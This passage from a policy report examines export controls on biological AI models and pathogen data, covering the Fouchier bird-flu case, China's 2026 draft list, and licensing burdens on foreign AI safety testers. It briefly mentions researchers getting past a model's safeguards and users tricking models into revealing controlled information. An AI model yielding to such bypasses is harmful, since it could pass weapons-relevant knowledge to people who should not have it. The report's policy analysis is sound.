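The last row is uncertain because a model's weights might count as technology for producing a listed pathogen. They would count only if they were "required" for production, which is hard to show for a model that predicts the shapes of proteins in general. The EAR also require a licence for almost any item if the exporter knows that the recipient will use it for biological weapons, but this catch-all does little to stop a recipient who hides that purpose.

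### The control on model weights

BIS issued its control on model weights in January 2025, in the last week of the Biden administration. According to Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg, the control applied to models trained with at least 10^26 computational operations and required authorisation to send their weights to a broad set of countries. Companies based in the United States and certain allied countries could still send the weights to any country not under an arms embargo.

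BIS exempted open weights, which anyone can download, so the control covered only closed weights, which a developer keeps private. It also exempted any closed model less powerful than the best open one, even if its training had used more than 10^26 operations. This was sensible, since there is little point in requiring a licence for a closed model when a foreign military can download a better one for free. As open models improved, more closed models would have become exempt without any change to the rule.

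Exporters had until 15 May 2025 to comply with most of the rule. That month, after protests from industry and allied governments, the Trump administration announced that it would not enforce the rule. The rule remained law for another 18 months, until its rescission on 19 November 2026. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access and Advanced* (2026) confirms that the rescission removed the list entry for model weights.

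The control would not have covered the best-known biological models even if BIS had enforced it. Evo 2, a model of genomes, took about 2 × 10^24 operations to train, a fiftieth of the threshold, and its developers released the weights openly. EvolutionaryScale kept the largest version of its protein model ESM3 closed, but training it took only about 10^24 operations.

President Biden's October 2023 order on AI required developers to report models trained with more than 10^26 operations, or more than 10^23 for models trained mainly on biological sequences. President Trump rescinded the order in January 2025. *Risk Mitigation for Biological Design Tools* (Rivera, 2025), a paper from a research consortium on engineering biology, argues that computing power is a poor guide to risk because a specialised model can be very capable after relatively little training. It favours thresholds based on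 what a model can do, but these need reliable tests and an agreed list of dangerous capabilities.

The November 2026 rule left the government relying on controls over chips and computing power. The Bureau of Industry and Security justified these controls partly by the risk that advanced AI could help a country develop more effective weapons of mass destruction. A data centre abroad now needs a licence to provide Chinese companies with computing power above a limit equivalent to roughly 750 Nvidia H100 chips. The limit may hold back a company training a large language model, but a small protein model needs much less computing power.

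### Why most sequence data are free to move

Scientists have put genetic sequences in public databases for decades. *The Dual-Use Frontier of AI-Enabled Biotechnology*, a report from Harvard's Belfer Center, describes the three main databases, which are in the United States, Europe and Japan and operate as one collaboration. They hold virus genomes along with details such as the host species and where and when each sample was collected. The EAR do not apply to this information because it is published.

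Unlike the satellite maker, which wanted to keep its drawing private, biologists normally want to publish, and many journals and funders require them to. Even before publication, the fundamental research exclusion exempts the results from the EAR. The EAR therefore mainly control data that a company or laboratory intends to keep secret, which are not necessarily the most dangerous data.

### Limits on human genomic data

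The United States restricts foreign access to one kind of sequence data, the genomes of its own people. These restrictions are separate from ITAR and the EAR and have different aims, such as protecting privacy and stopping foreign governments from building databases on Americans. In 2023 attackers used stolen passwords to expose genetic and ancestry data on millions of customers of the testing company 23andMe. The Belfer Center also raises the possibility of a weapon aimed at people with particular genes, though it concedes making one is still technically difficult.

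A Justice Department rule that took effect in April 2025 bars Americans from knowingly making certain deals that give countries of concern, or companies and people tied to them, access to genomic data on more than 100 Americans. As issued, the rule named China, Russia, Iran, North Korea, Cuba and Venezuela. For some other biological data, such as records of the proteins in a person's blood, the threshold is 1,000 people. The rule applies even if names are removed or the files are encrypted. It covers commercial arrangements, including sales, supply contracts, jobs and investments, but exempts federally funded research and data already in open public repositories.

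In the same month, NIH barred institutions in those countries from its controlled-access databases, where scientists must apply for permission to see data about individuals.

The Justice Department's rule and the NIH ban depend mostly on where people and institutions are, whereas deemed-export rules depend on nationality. A Chinese citizen living in Boston generally counts as a US person under the Justice Department's rule, and the NIH ban applies to a university in Beijing but not to a Chinese postdoctoral researcher at an American university. An American laboratory can therefore usually obey both rules without sorting its staff by nationality. For a security agency, the drawback is that someone who studies the data in Boston can later take home what they learned.

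Neither rule does much about dangerous pathogens. The Justice Department's even excludes pathogen data found within human samples.

### Proposals to restrict a little pathogen data

Most of the data used to train biological models carry little risk, so several researchers have proposed restricting only a small part of them. The data that worry them most link a virus's sequence to what the virus does, such as how easily it spreads or how well it escapes immunity. A genome alone gives only the sequence, but thousands of measurements of how mutations alter the virus could teach a model to predict the effects of mutations, and perhaps to design them.

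In February 2026 a group of scientists and biosecurity researchers proposed in the journal *Science* that governments sort biological data into five "biosecurity data levels". Most data would stay open. The strictest levels would apply to new data that could give models the most dangerous capabilities. Scientists with a legitimate need could still use this data under supervision.

Rivera also recommends tiered access for very sensitive datasets. The government would fund large, well-organised collections of biological data with access limits built in, so developers could get better data in return for accepting some control. NIH's controlled-access databases for human data are a working example of tiered access, though an approval process that suits a study of cancer patients might be too slow during an outbreak.

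These proposals would limit access for Americans as well as foreigners, which export controls do not do. An export licence requirement would not stop an American citizen in the United States from training a model on dangerous data, and a terrorist or careless researcher could be of any nationality. Tiered access therefore suits the risk of terrorism and accidents better than export controls, which are better suited to concerns about a foreign government's weapons programme.

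Developers can also leave risky data out of training. Evo 2's developers excluded the genomes of viruses that infect humans, animals and plants. Rivera considers this much less effective than controlling access, especially for open models, because a user can download the weights and train the model further on the missing data. Leaving data out of one model therefore achieves little while the same data are publicly available.

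### The Dutch bird flu paper

Only one European government is known to have used export law to control a biology paper before publication. In September 2011, Ron Fouchier, a virologist at Erasmus Medical Center in Rotterdam, announced that researchers there had made an H5N1 bird flu virus that spread through the air between ferrets, which catch flu much as humans do. H5N1 had killed more than half of the people with confirmed infections but did not spread easily between people. NIH had funded the work, and Fouchier wanted to publish it in *Science*.

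The American government asked its biosecurity advisory board to review the paper, along with a similar one by Yoshihiro Kawaoka of the University of Wisconsin. The board recommended leaving out some details of the methods. It had no legal authority to require this, according to *The Evolution of United States Governance Policies for Research Using Pathogens*. In March 2012, after reading a revised version, the board recommended publishing Fouchier's paper in full, although a third of its members disagreed.

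The Dutch government thought it had legal authority over publication. CIDRAP News' *Dutch export rules could block publication of Fouchier H5N1 study* reported a letter of 7 March 2012 in which the health minister told parliament that sending detailed information about the virus outside the European Union required an export permit. The EU's list of dual-use items included this type of bird flu virus and the technology for producing it. Emailing the manuscript to *Science*, which is based in Washington, would be an export, and doing so without a permit could bring six years in prison or a fine of €78,000.

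Many in the Dutch government wanted to block publication outright but lacked the legal tools, according to The Trench's *Understanding the Dutch export licence requirement for publishing life science research*, an interview with the Dutch biosecurity scholar Koos van der Bruggen. Officials therefore turned to export law. Fouchier applied for a permit under protest, and the government granted it on 27 April 2012.

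*Influenza Virus Research and EU Export Regulations* (Enemark, 2017) gives the fullest account of what followed. Erasmus objected that it should not have needed a permit. The government rejected the objection in December 2012, and a district court in Haarlem ruled for the government in September 2013. The EU rules exempted information in the public domain and "basic scientific research", and Fouchier claimed both exemptions.

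The court rejected the first claim because the study went beyond known methods, and it took the journal's interest as a sign that the findings were new. It rejected the second because it saw making an airborne virus as a practical goal. It also held that researchers cannot decide for themselves whether their work is basic research. The court thought exemptions should be narrow because a United Nations resolution obliges every country to stop the spread of biological weapons.

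An appeals court in Amsterdam annulled that ruling in mid-2015, but only on procedural grounds. Fouchier had asked for a permit and received one, so there was no harm to put right, and the lower court should not have heard the case. The appeals court did not decide whether the research was basic or whether the government could require a permit, so the case has produced no binding ruling. The Dutch government took the outcome as vindication, and van der Bruggen thought scientists would still be expected to apply. A researcher who wanted to test the rule could refuse to apply and go to court first.

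The licence seems to have caused only a short delay. The European Society for Virology's *ESV letter on Gain of function GOF research in Virology* (2015) complained that Kawaoka's paper came out on 2 May 2012 but Fouchier's, because of the permit, only on 22 June. Seven weeks can matter in a race to publish, but the permit may not explain the whole delay, since the American board had also been more doubtful about Fouchier's paper. The legal dispute lasted another three years. It is hard to see how the licence improved security, because the government approved the whole paper.

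The same paper would probably not have needed a licence under American rules. The EAR exclusion for fundamental research depends on whether scientists intend to publish, while the EU exemption depends on whether they have a practical aim. Much of modern biology has a practical aim and would fail the European test. Van der Bruggen questioned whether fundamental research still existed in the life sciences, and noted that Fouchier called his work fundamental in the export dispute but elsewhere described it as a way to prevent bird flu. A university that builds an AI model to design vaccines would have the same difficulty claiming the EU exemption.

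The case also showed how hard it is to define an export of information. Van der Bruggen said a paper in a Dutch journal might not have needed a permit, though readers around the world could have seen it within minutes. Fouchier had already described the results at a conference in Malta.

Enemark's main criticism is that the government could only refuse a permit or allow full publication. He proposes a third option, a permit to send the complete findings to a list of named scientists and health officials. Enemark admits that this would do less for a scientist's career than a published paper. This permit closely resembles the later proposals for tiered data access, except that a government would approve each group of recipients.

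### China's October 2026 draft

China has gone further than the United States in proposing to control biotechnology and AI together. On 16 October 2026, its commerce and science ministries published a draft that would add 40 technologies to the country's export-control catalogue, 14 as prohibited and 26 as restricted, which means that exporting them requires a licence. The catalogue applies to any transfer of technology out of mainland China through trade, investment or cooperation (Covington, *China revises catalogue of technologies prohibited or restricted from export*, 2023).

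Yicai Global's *China Proposes Export Controls on 40 AI, Biomedicine, and Solar Techs* (2026) gives the most detail on China's draft export controls, which would cover 23 AI technologies, 12 for solar power and five for biomedicine.

| Technology | Proposed treatment | Main exceptions |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Genetically modifying pathogens or enhancing their traits | Prohibited | None reported |
| Company-owned production platforms for cell therapies, gene therapies and a class of RNA drugs | Prohibited | Licensing and contract work that leave ownership in China |
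| Company-owned methods for finding new drug targets in those fields | Restricted | None reported |
| Core technology of large AI models trained on sensitive national data | Prohibited | Technology already public through open-source release or academic papers |
| Other important large AI models | Restricted | The same, as well as access through apps, websites and programming interfaces |

The draft, as Chinese and foreign media have reported, does not name biological AI models. Some could still fall under the general AI entries, for instance if officials decided that a large collection of Chinese genomes was sensitive national data. The exemption for public technology, which resembles the American one, would cover the many Chinese models with open weights.

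In China's draft export controls, only the entry on pathogens looks like a control on weapons, while the other biomedical entries mostly protect an industry. The draft would let Chinese companies keep licensing their drugs abroad but would stop foreigners from buying the platforms behind them. *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (Global Times, 2026) values that licensing business at more than $130 billion in 2025. *China looks to ban foreign acquisitions of critical biopharma platforms* (Liu, 2026) notes that Washington was also tightening its scrutiny of drug deals with China. China's commerce ministry called the revision routine and said it was not directed at any country.

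The public could comment on the draft until 15 November. China does not appear to have published a final list by early December 2026, but since 16 October Chinese exporters have had to register any transfer of a technology on the draft list with the commerce ministry, including transfers already under way.

### The case for controls and the case against

Supporters of stronger controls argue that AI is removing a barrier that protected the public. Making a dangerous pathogen has always taken practical skill that people cannot learn from a paper. Enemark cites research on past weapons programmes which found that their success depended on organisation and management, and that these are hard to pass on. These difficulties were a good reason not to worry too much about any one publication. The Belfer Center argues that language models and open biological tools now help users find literature,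 plan experiments and solve problems that once took years of experience. If that is right, the same published data are becoming more dangerous.

Supporters also point out that releasing a model's weights cannot be undone. Anyone can then copy the weights, remove the safeguards and run the model in private. Controls therefore have to apply before release, when the developer may not yet know what the model can do.

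Many people who build these models reply that the risks are small and poorly defined. At a January 2025 workshop, several protein designers argued that a design harms nobody until someone makes it, and that most designs fail in the laboratory. They would rather strengthen the checks that DNA suppliers make on orders. Rivera agrees that these checks are essential but thinks models may soon need far fewer attempts to find a design that works. The Belfer Center also notes that American rules do not bind every private supplier, and an AI-designed sequence may not resemble anything on a supplier's list of dangerous sequences.

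Controls on models would also affect different people than controls on satellites do. University groups build many of the biological models, and Rivera warns that most of these groups could not afford to run a secure service that lets approved users query a model without downloading it. Other scientists would find it harder to improve a model they could not inspect. Rivera concludes that current models probably do not justify such limits but that more powerful ones soon might. The consortium represents people whom the limits would affect, although Rivera is more open to them than many of the scientists who build the models.

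Restricting biological data has a drawback that satellite controls did not. Such data are scarce compared with the text used to train language models, so withholding a dataset could noticeably weaken a model for designing vaccines. Scarcity also strengthens the case for restrictions, because relatively few laboratories produce new measurements of how viruses behave, and a funder could set conditions before the work begins.

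Data controls could also damage the cooperation that produces the data. Countries where bird flu circulates send virus samples abroad under a 2011 international agreement and expect to share in the benefits. During the Fouchier dispute, the director of NIH warned that withholding methods could endanger that agreement. An export control that gave allies access but excluded poorer countries would be especially hard to defend to the governments that supplied the samples. If those governments stopped sending samples, scientists everywhere would learn about new strains later.

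Much of the disagreement depends on how much a model or dataset adds to what is already available. Fouchier argued that the methods were widely known, so publishing them added no risk. Enemark answered that a paper gathers scattered knowledge into one clear account, so a reader needs less time and skill. A biological AI model does this on a much larger scale. Researchers can partly measure what a model or dataset adds by comparing how well people or models perform harmless stand-in tasks with and without the restricted data. Rivera wants the government to define the capabilities of concern first, because without a definition neither a developer nor a licensing officer can tell which models to restrict.

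## Foreign experts and collaborators in biology and AI safety testing

Before releasing a new model, the leading American AI companies test whether it could help someone make a biological weapon. Many of the people qualified to run these tests are foreign nationals. In December 2025, Bloomfield and colleagues argued that showing them test results can be a deemed export, even in an office in San Francisco. A company may then have to wait for a licence, leave out its foreign experts, or risk breaking the law.

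### What the testers see

Testers ask a model short questions about biological weapons and set it longer tasks, such as designing a pathogen's sequence and writing a matching laboratory protocol. They talk to it at length to find out whether it would make an attacker more skilful, and have it engineer harmless organisms as stand-ins for dangerous ones. They also record how easily a user could bypass the model's safeguards.

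The prompts, answers and reports from these tests may contain controlled information. If a Canadian employee prompts a model for a method of making the toxin ricin, a detailed answer could fall under the EAR. If an American contractor shows a British employee a test protocol that reveals how to turn anthrax spores into a weapon, the protocol could fall under ITAR. Engineers who use the results to improve the safeguards may have to share the same information again. Companies also use outside testers, including the UK government's AI Security Institute. One round of tests could therefore need several authorisations from two departments.

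The exclusion for published information is of limited help because companies keep their test results confidential, and a model trained only on published papers can still combine their findings into instructions that nobody has published.

There is some evidence that models produce controlled information. Just Security's *AI Model Outputs Demand the Attention of Export Control Agencies* describes tests by the Law Reform Institute, where two of Bloomfield's co-authors work. The institute asked models from four leading American developers plain questions about military items, without trying to bypass safeguards. It worked with an expert who had classified items for the State Department, and found that every model gave answers that ITAR would probably control in at least one category of the Munitions List. Nobody tested the answers by building anything from them, and the institute kept the categories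 secret, so outsiders cannot tell whether biology was among them.

### Which testers need a licence

Under the EAR, whether sharing controlled technology with a foreign tester requires a licence depends heavily on the tester's nationality. Many controlled biological technologies need no licence for nationals of the Australia Group's members, which include most American allies. ITAR has exemptions for Canada, Britain and Australia, but these do not cover information about biological agents.

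| Tester | Information under the EAR | Information under ITAR |
| --- | --- | --- |
| US citizen or green card holder | No licence | No licence |
| British, Canadian or German national | Often no licence | State Department approval |
| South African national | BIS licence, unless an exception applies | State Department approval |
| Official from outside the Australia Group, working with the US or an allied government on biodefence | Possibly no licence, under an exception for government use | State Department approval |

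Most of the people in Bloomfield and colleagues' examples are Canadian, British or from the European Union. Sharing EAR information with them counts as an export but will often need no licence. The article's example of valuable foreign expertise is a paper in *Science* on weaknesses in DNA suppliers' checks. That paper had authors in the United States, Britain and Switzerland, which all belong to the Australia Group.

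The burden therefore falls mainly on testers from other countries and on tests that produce ITAR information. ITAR covers only agents developed or modified as weapons, so a question about growing a natural virus would normally stay under the EAR. But a good test also has to include questions about weapons. Bloomfield and colleagues do not estimate how much of a typical test would fall under ITAR, so it is hard to know how many British or Canadian testers would need approval.

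Replacing foreign testers with Americans would not remove every legal doubt. The EAR also forbid Americans from providing any service they know "may assist or benefit" the development of biological weapons, anywhere in the world. An American who gets a model to describe how to modify a pathogen might worry about breaking this rule. Bloomfield and colleagues think a good-faith test plainly does not break it, but they want BIS to confirm this in writing.

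### A month for a licence, weeks for a test

Competition pushes companies to finish their tests within weeks, but Bloomfield and colleagues estimate that a first licence takes a month or more. Their estimate is reasonable, given that BIS took an average of 62 days in 2025.

Both departments can issue licences that last several years and cover repeated disclosures to the same people. A company with a regular group of testers might therefore have to wait only once for each of them, but it would still have trouble adding a specialist at short notice. A State Department authorisation must also specify the technical data it covers, which is awkward when the test is meant to discover what the model can produce.

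OpenAI's head of global affairs, Lehane (2025), wrote to the White House science office on 27 October 2025 to ask that BIS and the State Department either issue general authorisations for safety work or confirm that companies did not need them. The request covered exports and deemed exports in chemical, biological, radiological, nuclear and "other sensitive domains". Lehane argued that companies could then test their models with vetted staff without a lengthy licensing process.

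BIS does not appear to have replied publicly by early December 2026. The undated Just Security article reports that neither BIS nor the State Department had issued authoritative guidance on how export controls apply to what models produce.

The delays in these accounts are predictions. Bloomfield and colleagues do not describe a test that started late or name an expert whom a company left out, and Lehane gives no example or figure. Universities in 2001, by contrast, had particular cases to describe. OpenAI's request is evidence that at least one developer thought the problem worth raising, but in the same letter the company asked for lighter regulation of many other things, from power lines to government cloud services. The companies could settle much of the question by publishing how many licences they applied for, how long they waited and how many testers they excluded.

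### Eighteen days in June 2026

The clearest documented interruption came from an emergency order about hacking. On 9 June 2026, Anthropic released two versions of a new model, Fable 5 for general use, with strong safeguards, and Mythos 5 for selected computer security partners, with fewer. Amazon researchers then found a way past some of Fable 5's safeguards and used it to identify software flaws.

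On 12 June the Commerce Department ordered Anthropic to stop all foreign nationals from using either model. The order covered foreign nationals inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026). HSF Kramer's *License to model* (2026) reports that the company had 90 minutes to comply, and calls the order the first use of export controls to restrict foreign access to the most advanced AI models. Anthropic's *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) says the company had no reliable way to check users' nationality in real time, so it cut off everyone, including Americans.

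The UK's AI Security Institute helped test Fable 5's safeguards before the launch. If the order had come a few weeks earlier, the institute's British staff would have needed a licence to do so, even though Britain is in the Australia Group.

The government relaxed the order in two steps. *Commerce Eased Its Block on Anthropic's Mythos, But Major Questions Remain* (Reddie, 2026) quotes a letter of 26 June that let a list of trusted organisations use Mythos 5 again. The letter also exempted those organisations' foreign employees, and Anthropic's, from the licence requirement, "including deemed exports". On 30 June the Commerce Department lifted the controls on both models.

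That letter shows one way to write a general authorisation. It approved people by employer rather than by nationality. But it applied to only one model, and it removed a requirement the same department had imposed two weeks earlier.

The episode shows that foreign testers can lose access to a model overnight. It is weak evidence of how long ordinary licensing delays a biology test, because the government acted without warning and was concerned about cyberattacks. The security gain looks small, because Anthropic found that several weaker models, including one from a Chinese company, could identify the same flaws. Anthropic had an interest in that finding, but other researchers could check it by giving the models the same task.

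The legal basis for the order was also doubtful. The department used an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once and tells a single company that it now needs a licence. BIS has often sent such letters to chip companies about customers in China. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive* (2026) calls the breadth of this one unprecedented. According to Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?*, the letter cited a rule about military-intelligence users in countries such as China and Russia but applied to every foreign national.

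The same essay questions whether using a closed model is an export at all. Users see the model's answers but not its weights, and BIS explained in 2016 that potential access to technology alone is not a "release". The strongest objection is that a foreign company can train its own model on a closed model's answers to a huge number of questions, a method called distillation. The essay replies that engineers can also reconstruct source code from object code with enough work, yet the deemed-export rule does not cover object code. Legion, a legal technology company with staff in Canada, made a similar argument about access when it sued the government on 23 June.

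A later loss of testing is harder to attribute to export controls. ITPro's *Anthropic reportedly withholds access to Mythos 5.1 from UK safety testing body* cites a *Financial Times* report that the UK institute could not test Mythos 5.1 before its launch on 1 September 2026, although similar American organisations could. The June controls were no longer in force by then. Anthropic may have been wary of another order, or it may have had commercial or political reasons, so the case should not count as a harm caused by export controls without better evidence.

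### Could liability lead to more testing?

Export law may also give companies a reason to test their models before release. Bloomfield and colleagues point out that if a public model gives controlled biological information to a foreign user, the company that built or runs the model may be responsible for an illegal export. A company that took this risk seriously would want to know what its model could disclose. The Just Security article adds that civil liability for export violations does not depend on fault, so a developer might be liable even when a user tricked the model into answering.

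The argument assumes that the developer is the exporter because, according to Just Security, the developer chooses the safeguards and decides who gets access. But Latham & Watkins' *What the Remote Access Security Act Means for Export Controls Compliance Programs* describes a 2009 opinion in which BIS decided that a cloud-computing provider is not the exporter when a customer uses its computers to create controlled technology and then sends it abroad. An AI developer could claim that it too only provides a service. The comparison is weak on the most important point, because a model may supply expertise that the user lacks, whereas a cloud customer brings the expertise.

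Neither article cites a case in which the government penalised a developer for a model's answer, so the incentive may not be strong yet. It could even work the other way, because a company that tests its model and finds controlled answers can no longer plead ignorance. Knowledge can turn a civil violation into a criminal one, so a cautious lawyer might prefer that the company write less down.

### Safe harbours for testers

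Bloomfield and colleagues propose starting with guidance that explains which licences suit safety tests and sets a deadline for licensing decisions. BIS and the State Department would then each create a safe harbour, an exemption that lets approved organisations share test material with foreign specialists without applying each time. To qualify, an organisation might have to screen its staff, follow biosecurity procedures, keep records for the government to inspect and undergo regular audits.

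OpenAI asked for a broader exemption. Its letter mentions vetted personnel but does not propose audits or record-keeping. Audits would matter because an unchecked exemption for "safety testing" could cover almost any research on the weapons information a model contains.

Officials might also limit the proposed safe harbour to nationals of low-risk countries. If they used Australia Group membership as the test, the exemption would help mostly under ITAR, since many testers from member countries already need no licence under the EAR. It would not help a South African specialist under either set of rules, because South Africa is not a member.

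In the meantime, companies can use technology control plans, as universities and defence contractors already do. These plans set out who may see controlled information. An AI company's plan would include logging what employees ask internal models, which may lack the safeguards of the public versions. The plan is meant to keep foreign employees away from the few answers that require a licence, so that they can go on doing the rest of their work. It doesn't replace a licence where one is required.

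### One postdoc, three settings

A virologist from South Africa, which is not in the Australia Group, works as a postdoctoral researcher at an American university on a temporary visa. The researcher's access to information depends less on how dangerous the information is than on whether anyone plans to publish it.

| Setting | Main rule | Who decides |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A university model that the team will publish with its weights | The EAR's fundamental research exclusion | The researchers and their university |
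| A company's closed model | The deemed-export rule, though its reach is unsettled | The company at first, then BIS or the State Department |
| A restricted dataset on dangerous viruses | The dataset's own terms, and the deemed-export rule if the data are needed to produce a listed virus | The dataset's custodian and, separately, BIS |

In the first setting, the postdoc can normally build, train and test the model like any American colleague, without the team having to ask the government. But if a company shared its secret method for producing a listed virus with the team as training data, that method would still be controlled.

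If the tests show that the model can design a more dangerous virus, and the researchers keep those results private as a precaution, the exclusion no longer applies. The postdoc may then need a licence to see any more of the results if they amount to technology for producing a listed virus, despite having helped to produce the earlier ones.

In the second setting, an AI company hires the postdoc to test a closed model. No entry on the control lists names the model, so the postdoc can probably use it unless BIS sends the company another letter like the one of June 2026. But if the model produces unpublished instructions for making a listed virus, the company would probably need a BIS licence before the postdoc could read them, while a British tester might need none. If the instructions concern a virus modified as a weapon, both testers would need the State Department's approval. The company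 has to judge which kind of answer the model has produced, and Just Security notes that this can take an expert hours, but the tester reads the answer as soon as it appears. A company that wanted to be safe would get the licence before the test, or have an American read the answers first.

The third setting involves unpublished measurements of how mutations change the way a flu virus spreads. The laboratory or funder that holds the data decides who may use them, and it would screen an American applicant too. Because approved users may not pass the data on, the data are not "published" under the EAR. If the data are needed to produce a listed virus, the postdoc must have a BIS licence as well as the holder's approval, whereas an American would need only the approval.

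Proposals for tiered access to pathogen data are meant to treat Americans and foreigners alike, but they could lead to a nationality test for some of the data. Export controls exempt published information, and data that had been open to everyone would lose that exemption if access were restricted. A safe harbour for approved users would prevent this, if BIS agreed to create one.

### Funding limits are not export controls

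The postdoc may also face restrictions outside ITAR and the EAR. In an executive order of 5 May 2025, President Trump told agencies to stop funding dangerous gain-of-function research, which makes pathogens more harmful or infectious, in countries such as China and Iran and in others without adequate oversight. A few days earlier, NIH had announced that it would stop making grants in which an American institution passes part of the money to a foreign partner until it had a new system for tracking such payments.

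Like NIH's database ban of April 2025, these limits depend on where an institution is, so they affect partners abroad but not foreign researchers in American laboratories. If the postdoc's old laboratory in South Africa was to receive part of an American grant, the NIH policy could hold up the money even though every result was meant for publication. An export licence would not help, because export rules would not be the obstacle. A foreign partner that brings its own money, however, may still need a licence to receive a controlled virus or the unpublished know-how for producing it.

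A fall in joint biology papers with foreign laboratories after 2025 could come from a lost grant, a closed database or a licence requirement. Anyone measuring the burden of export controls on biology will have to separate these causes, because only a fall caused by a licence requirement would be evidence about the controls.

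## Which lessons carry over from satellites to biology

The 1999 satellite rule did much of its harm by delaying sales to allies, who could buy from European makers instead, and nobody has shown that it slowed China's programmes. Controls on biological AI could turn out better or worse, depending on how closely the two technologies resemble each other. In the table, the satellite record is "too gloomy" a guide where a biological control would probably do less harm or protect more than the 1999 rule did, and "too mild" where it would probably do more harm or protect less.

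| Feature | Satellites around 1999 | Biological AI models and data | The satellite record as a guide |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Number of producers | A few large companies | Hundreds of groups in 76 countries | Too mild |
| Foreign availability | Good European alternatives | Advanced models in 24 countries, but shared controls on listed pathogens | Too mild for models, too gloomy for pathogens |
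| Ease of copying | Years of engineering | Minutes, for anyone who has the weights | Too mild after release, too gloomy before it |
| Already public | Little of the design data | Most sequence data and many models | Too gloomy about burden, too mild about protection |
| Foreign nationals in the workforce | Few in aerospace | More than half of postdoctoral researchers | Too mild |
| Feared user | The Chinese state | States, small groups and individuals | Too gloomy about secrets, too mild about attackers at home |
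| Undoing a mistake | A bad rule took 15 years to reverse | Nobody can recall a released model | Too gloomy about acting early |

### Where biology is harder to control

Satellites came from a handful of large companies, whereas many biological AI tools come from small university groups. RAND Europe, a policy research institute, counted 1,131 tools from 76 countries, mostly by searching scientific papers. The 57 it chose to represent the most advanced work came from 24 countries (Zakaria 2026, *Global Risk Index AI-Enabled Biological Tools*). Many such tools need only modest computing power and open data. A licensing office would have to find and classify far more products than it did with satellites.

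The National Academies committee that reviewed export controls in 2009 concluded that unilateral U.S. controls were useful only where the United States was the sole supplier or dominated the market. Biological models come from 24 countries, which suggests that few of them meet this condition, although the number of countries does not show which country's models are best.

Much of the biological AI and data is also public, whereas satellite makers kept their drawings secret. More than 60% of the biological AI tools that RAND thought most in need of action are open source. Publication makes a control less burdensome but also less protective, because a biologist who works with open models and open data does not need a licence.

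A rule on biological AI or data would, where it applied, affect a larger share of researchers than the satellite rule did. Lohmeyer and colleagues wrote that American aerospace programmes had far fewer foreign students than other subjects. In 2024, 58% of postdoctoral researchers in American science (40,746 of 69,877) held temporary visas, according to the National Center for Science and Engineering Statistics' *Postdoc employment, by sex, citizenship status, race, and ethnicity*. The center found the same share a year earlier in biological and biomedical engineering. Temporary visa holders earned 62% of doctorates in computer and information science, according to ITIF's *Temporary visa holder doctorate recipients S&E fields have increased* (2024). Deemed-export rules cover all these visa holders, though those from Australia Group countries would often need no licence.

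### Where acting early could do more

A customer who buys a satellite cannot make a second one from it, but anyone with a model's weights can copy them perfectly, so an export control achieves almost nothing once the weights are public. Before release, however, the developer may hold the only copy, and a single decision can keep the model from everyone else, which is a greater effect than any decision about a satellite had. The same applies to new measurements of how a virus behaves, as long as only one laboratory has them.

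Congress wrote the 1999 rule with the Chinese state in mind. A state that cannot buy a technology can pay its own engineers to develop it, and Chinese firms applied for more patents after the 2007 controls. The Belfer Center describes a hypothetical attack by an individual with minimal training, who could not build a substitute for an advanced model. Keeping such a model secret might therefore work better against small groups than the satellite rule worked against China. But export licensing would not stop an American attacker in the United States.

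Wrongly restricting a technology is also easier to correct than wrongly releasing it. The government could reverse the satellite rule, though slowly, and American manufacturers won back much of their market. Loral could not take back its advice to Chinese engineers, but only one country had received it. Anyone in the world can download a model with open weights, and its developer cannot recall it. This is a good reason for short, early controls on a model that nobody has tested yet. If officials hold back a model for six months and it proves harmless, researchers lose six months.

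Allies are also more likely to cooperate on biology than they were on satellites. The National Academies committee noted that the international groups that control weapons of mass destruction work better than the one for conventional arms, because their members agree that controls are needed. European satellite makers could take over sales that the United States blocked, but a German laboratory cannot simply do the same with pathogens, because the Australia Group's members share control lists. Their agreement does not yet seem to extend to biological AI models.

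### Choices in writing a rule

The 1999 law covered a whole category, down to minor parts. A biological rule written the same way could cover every tool that predicts a protein's shape. A narrow list of dangerous capabilities, such as predicting which mutations let a pandemic virus escape immunity, seems better overall. RAND's *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools* rates 13 of the 57 advanced tools "Red" (high concern) and 15 "Amber" (needing case-by-case assessment). Officers could examine 13 tools properly and add a new one when tests gave cause for concern. A narrow list will still miss some risks. GovAI's *Managing Risks from AI-Enabled Biological Tools* warns that training compute may not identify the risky tools, and Zakaria points out that fixed categories miss tools that become dangerous in combination.

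Models can be added to and removed from a control list quickly only if an agency, rather than Congress, keeps the list. Congress put satellites on the Munitions List by statute and did not let the president remove them until January 2013. The Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) can move much faster. In September 2025 it extended its controls to affiliates of the foreign companies on its lists, then suspended the rule about six weeks later. In November 2026 it prolonged the suspension until January 2027 without asking for public comment (BIS, *Extension of the Suspension of Expansion of End-User Controls for Affiliates*, 2026).

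The discretion that lets an agency drop a bad rule in six weeks also lets it drop a good one as quickly, or never write it. The House Foreign Affairs Committee (2024) complained of a "fossilized licensing bureaucracy". According to Washington Tariff & Trade Letter's *McCaul Report Calls for Export Control Reform*, the committee's majority staff objected that BIS sits in a department meant to increase exports, and that a legal duty to identify "foundational" technologies had produced no controls on them. Congress could meet part of this objection by requiring BIS to assess certain capabilities and publish its reasons, while letting the agency decide what goes on the control list. The U.S. Code already lets the Commerce Department choose how strictly to control an emerging technology.

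The Defense and State Departments took until 2012 to conclude that controls on widely available satellites brought no noticeable security benefit. A fixed review date might have produced that finding sooner. In 2009 the National Academies committee proposed an expiry rule that would have applied every year to controls imposed by the United States alone. A year is not too short for biology, since most of the 57 advanced tools in RAND's study had appeared in the 18 months before it. But officials can ignore review dates. In 1991 an earlier National Academies panel had to ask the government to enforce an expiry clause that was already law. Automatic expiry would fix that, but a control on a dangerous model could then lapse because a short-staffed agency missed a date. Automatic expiry is therefore better suited to controls on tools that other countries also supply than to controls on a secret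 model that could help someone build a weapon.

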